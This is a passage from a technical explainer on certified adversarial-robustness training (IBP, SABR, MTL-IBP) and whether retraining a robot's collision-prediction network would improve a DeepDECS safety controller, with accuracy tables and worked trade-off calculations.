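over all rivals, where L is the Lipschitz constant of the difference between the two scores. The true class beats the extra class exactly when the certificate holds. With a margin of 0.6, an L of 10 and an ε of 0.05, it does so by only 0.1, so training still has a strong incentive to widen the margin or lower L. Multiplying all the scores by a constant does not make the certificate hold, because the margin and L grow by the same factor.

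For disturbances that limit the change in each pixel, the most successful methods use interval bound propagation (IBP). The intervals are very wide at first, so training starts with a tiny ε and raises it gradually, originally over hundreds of passes through the data. Two newer methods mix interval bounds with attacks:

- **SABR** uses PGD to find a harmful image and computes intervals only for a small box around it. If the box is a tenth as wide as the full region, the intervals are much narrower.
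- **MTL-IBP** takes a weighted average of the verified and adversarial losses. With a weight of 0.1 on the verified loss, the example above gives 0.1 × 1.31 + 0.9 × 0.47 = 0.56.

Either loss can be lower than the true worst case, so a low training loss does not prove that the worst-case loss is low. This does not affect the final guarantee, because a sound verifier still has to check the finished network.

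### Why tighter bounds can train worse networks

Linear bounds are usually tighter than intervals, but Mao and colleagues note that training with them often produces worse networks. They add that earlier studies attribute this to a loss that is less smooth, can jump suddenly, and changes a lot when the weights change slightly.

The small network f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5), with x between 0.4 and 0.6, shows how CROWN's bound can jump. CROWN commonly gives a ReLU's lower line a slope of 1 if the neuron's range extends further above zero than below it, and a slope of 0 otherwise. The second ReLU's input ranges from −0.1 to 0.1, equally far on both sides of zero. A tiny change in the constant 0.5 can therefore move the upper bound on f from about 0.5 to 0.6, although f itself hardly changes. The interval bound stays at about 0.6. Gradient descent follows small changes in the loss, so it handles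 such jumps badly.

Training can also adapt the network to a loose verifier. Mao and colleagues used IBP to train a network on CIFAR-10 photographs to withstand changes of 2/255 per pixel (two brightness steps). The network withstood their attacks on 56.10% of the test images, and a complete verifier certified 55.99%, so almost every image that withstood the attacks was provably robust. But the network classified only 67% of undisturbed images correctly, because keeping intervals narrow through many layers severely restricts what a network can learn. SABR and MTL-IBP relax this restriction.

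Tighter bounds sometimes help. CROWN-IBP, which computes linear bounds for the final output from interval bounds on the earlier layers, raised certified accuracy from 56.0% to 57.1% at a perturbation radius of 2/255 but lowered it from 35.3% to 32.6% at 8/255.

### Accuracy with and without certified training

Mao and colleagues trained the same type of network with each method and tuned the settings systematically. Each entry below gives the ordinary accuracy and then the certified accuracy, which is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust.

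| Dataset and ε | Ordinary training | IBP | SABR | MTL-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 0.1 | 99.5% | 98.9%, 98.3% | 99.1%, 98.4% | 99.2%, 98.4% |
| Handwritten digits, 0.3 | 99.5% | 98.5%, 93.8% | 98.7%, 93.7% | 98.7%, 93.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 91.3% | 67.5%, 56.0% | 77.9%, 63.6% | 78.8%, 64.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 91.3% | 48.5%, 35.3% | 52.7%, 35.3% | 54.3%, 35.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 48.0% | 26.8%, 19.8% | 30.6%, 21.0% | 36.0%, 27.7% |

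Certified training lowers accuracy on digits by at most one percentage point. On CIFAR-10, networks trained with the best certified method make 2.4 times as many errors as ordinarily trained networks at the smaller ε, and more than five times as many at the larger ε.

Most of this accuracy loss comes from making the network verifiable rather than robust. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, adversarial training with PGD reached 88.7% accuracy, 2.6 points below ordinary training, and MTL-IBP was another 9.8 points lower. The adversarially trained network was also more accurate under attack, at 72.4% compared with 67.7% for MTL-IBP, although a stronger attack might reduce its lead. An adversarially trained network with a confidence check may therefore be the better choice for a method like DeepDECS, which relies on measured error rates.

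Comparisons between training methods depend heavily on tuning. On MNIST digits with a perturbation radius of 0.3, earlier publications reported certified accuracies of 93.4% for SABR and 93.1% for the older IBP. When both were carefully tuned, IBP was slightly ahead, with 93.8% to SABR's 93.7%.

A single pair of accuracy figures also doesn't show how an engineer can trade ordinary accuracy for certified accuracy. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) therefore compute a Pareto front for each method from 300 training configurations per benchmark. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, their best SABR networks beat earlier results by more than one point in both accuracies. On TinyImageNet, MTL-IBP gained about two points in both. SABR generally suits engineers who want high ordinary accuracy, and MTL-IBP suits those who want more certified images.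 At 8/255, all the methods perform similarly, and Kaulen and colleagues find only marginal progress since the first IBP methods.

Even these results are somewhat optimistic. In their main study, Kaulen and colleagues chose their settings on the test images, as researchers in this field commonly do, to keep the results comparable. When they chose the settings on separate images, every front was worse, though part of the drop may come from having less training data, because they took those images from the training set. An engineer who uses DeepDECS should keep a third set of images for the error counts, because counts from images that guided the training would make the controller look safer than it is.

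Certified accuracy in these studies also depends on verifiers that may run for up to 1,000 seconds per image. Kaulen and colleagues found that a limit of 100 seconds gave the same fronts on CIFAR-10 and cut the verification time for MTL-IBP at 2/255 from 1,311 to 208 hours. They suggest that future training methods should aim for networks that are quick to verify. Verification speed matters even more for a controller that uses the certificates at run time.

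### Did DeepDECS retrain its network?

Theorem 4 applies to the DeepDECS comparison of set-ups with and without a robustness check only if all the set-ups used the same network, so it does not apply if the robustness set-up used a network retrained with the GloRo loss.

The descriptions all indicate that the robustness set-up used the original network. In the preprint, Calinescu and colleagues write that they added the GloRo layer "to the trained collision prediction DNN". Their journal paper describes only one training run for the robot, with an ordinary loss, and they present the driver network as an existing one. Their project page also lists a pre-trained network among the method's inputs. The theorem therefore applies, and the robot's accuracy should be the same in all four set-ups.

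The networks and data are public, so a direct test is possible. If the confusion matrices for the robustness check and the confidence check had different totals, the network must have changed.

The Lipschitz certificate accepted so many inputs without special training probably because the product of the layers' factors stays fairly small in the robot's network, which has only five inputs and three layers of weights. A deep camera network such as TaxiNet would be much less likely to pass.

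### How much accuracy the robot could afford to lose

Suppose an engineer did retrain the robot's network to get more certificates. Let m be the share of collision courses that the network misses, and a the share of harmless encounters in which it correctly gives an all-clear. Let r and s be the shares of these missed collisions and correct all-clears that pass the check. A robot that proceeds only on all-clears that pass has q₁ = m·r and q₂ = a·s in the collision formula. For a fixed number of waits, the collision probability rises with q₁/q₂, which is

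(m / a) × (r / s).

The first factor describes the network, and the second describes the check. For the original network with the confidence check, m is 9.5%, a is 77.6%, r is 34% and s is 75%, so the product is 0.055. Without a check, the second factor is 1 and the product is 0.122. At 0.81 waits per trip, these products correspond to the hand-calculated collision probabilities of 1.2% and 2.5%.

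Suppose the retrained network's certificate accepts 90% of correct all-clears and still only 34% of missed collisions (both figures are invented). The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the network can lose before it is no safer than the original, with 0.81 waits per trip in every case.

| The loss affects | Compared with the original, no check | Compared with the original, confidence check |
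|---|---|---|
| Collision courses only | 16 points | 2 points |
| Harmless encounters only | 19 points | 13 points |
| Both equally | 12 points | 1.7 points |

Retraining is better than having no check, even if accuracy falls a lot. But an engineer can add the confidence check to the original network without retraining it, so the last column is the fair comparison. There, if both classes lose accuracy equally, retraining is worthwhile only if the loss is less than two percentage points, and certified training lowered accuracy by at least 12 points on CIFAR-10. The robot's task is much simpler than recognising photographs, so its actual loss could be far smaller.

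The invented certificate is also optimistic, because a certificate that accepts more correct all-clears usually accepts more missed collisions too. If r rose from 34% to more than 41%, the retrained network would be worse even if it lost no accuracy.

With two classes, the certificate only compares the margin with ε × L, so the engineer can get almost any verified share from the original network by changing ε. A larger verified share is therefore not in itself a good reason to retrain a network for DeepDECS. Retraining reduces collisions only if it improves the network's predictions or makes the margin better at separating right predictions from wrong ones.

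### Uneven losses across classes

Losing accuracy on collision courses reduces the robot's safety much more than losing the same amount on harmless encounters, but overall accuracy doesn't reflect this difference. Collision courses make up 11% of the 49,000 test inputs, so losing two points on them lowers overall accuracy by only about 0.2 points, yet it cancels the whole safety benefit of the better certificate. It takes a loss of 13 points on harmless encounters to cancel that benefit, which lowers overall accuracy by almost 12 points.

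A network that always answered "not on a collision course" would have a certified accuracy of 89% on the test inputs, higher than the actual network's ordinary accuracy of 79%, but it would miss every collision. Certified training can push a network toward giving the same answer for every input, because that is the easiest way to be robust. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* counts a training run as degenerate if more than 80% of the predictions fall into one class or if accuracy drops below 60%. For a controller, the engineer should also set a minimum accuracy for each dangerous class.

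Combining two certified networks may not solve the problem. Mao and colleagues found that such networks make many of the same mistakes, so a second one would catch fewer errors than its accuracy suggests. They also see potential for certified training to improve accuracy on images unlike the training data, which could help when light or weather changes. This finding is tentative and comes from image benchmarks.

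### The choice of epsilon

A larger ε covers more disturbances but lowers accuracy further. On CIFAR-10, raising it from two to eight brightness steps lowered MTL-IBP's accuracy from 79% to 54% and its certified accuracy from 64% to 35%. Even eight steps would not cover the difference between a bright and a dark taxiway. Kaulen and colleagues also found that training with a larger ε than the one used for verification can raise certified accuracy, so engineers should tune the two values separately.

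The inputs to the robot's network are scaled so that 10 units of distance correspond to 1. An ε of 0.05 therefore allows the other agent's position to shift by half a unit, which is the robot's radius, or that agent's heading to change by 9 degrees.

In this example, an agent stands still ahead of the robot. Both are discs with a radius of 0.5, so they collide if the agent's centre is in the strip within 1 unit of the robot's path. A position can be certified correctly only if it is at least ε from the edges of this strip. The table gives the largest share of positions that could be certified correctly, even for a perfect network, if the agent stands up to 10 units to either side of the path.

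| ε | Shift in position | Positions in the robot's path | Other positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1 units | 90% | 99% |
| 0.05 | 0.5 units | 50% | 94% |
| 0.10 | 1 unit | 0% | 89% |

The dangerous class loses its certificates much faster because it occupies a narrow strip. With an ε of 0.1, no warning about such an agent could be both correct and certified. Training for that ε would make the requirements for the two classes conflict, and the network might reduce its loss by sacrificing accuracy on the smaller one. An engineer can avoid this by working out how large a disturbance the sensors can cause, then checking that every dangerous class is wide enough to accommodate it.

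### Training for proofs about the whole loop

Retraining is easier to justify when the controller relies on the proof itself. DeepDECS can compensate for a loose certificate by counting errors, but a loose output range directly enlarges a perception error bound, a conformal prediction set or a reachable set.

Such training cut the median bound on the change in commands by 42% for Huang and colleagues' robot arm. If it narrowed the emergency-braking car's range of commands by the same proportion, from 0.2 to about 0.12, the box of possible states after two seconds would shrink from about 3.3 metres in distance and 2.5 metres per second in speed to about 2.4 metres and 1.6 metres per second. This calculation is only an illustration, because the two systems are very different and the range would not stay constant.

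Narrow command ranges do not by themselves make a car safer. A controller that always applies half the braking force has a range of zero width, but it would hit some obstacles that a better controller avoids. Training therefore has to reward good driving as well as narrow ranges. An engineer should compare the networks on the number of starting states from which the car provably stops.

Training can also aim to make the whole loop safe. As Calinescu and colleagues describe it, Ivanov and colleagues developed a technique for training controllers that map sensor readings directly to actions, so that the system meets a non-probabilistic safety specification. The proof covers the actual network instead of a table of its error rates. Calinescu and colleagues consider the technique extremely compute-intensive and practically infeasible for networks with thousands or millions of parameters. More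 recent verifiers have handled camera loops with tens of thousands of parameters, but a single proof can take many minutes, and a training method would have to repeat the proof every time the weights change.

The image benchmarks don't show whether certified training makes a vehicle safer, because they contain no controller. A fair test would pair the original and retrained networks each with its own best controller and compare collisions at the same average delay. An engineer could use DeepDECS to compute controllers for several networks from a certified-training Pareto front, then keep the best trade-offs from the combined set. If the engineer also includes the original network, retraining cannot make the best available trade-offs worse, provided the error probabilities are accurate and the search is exhaustive.
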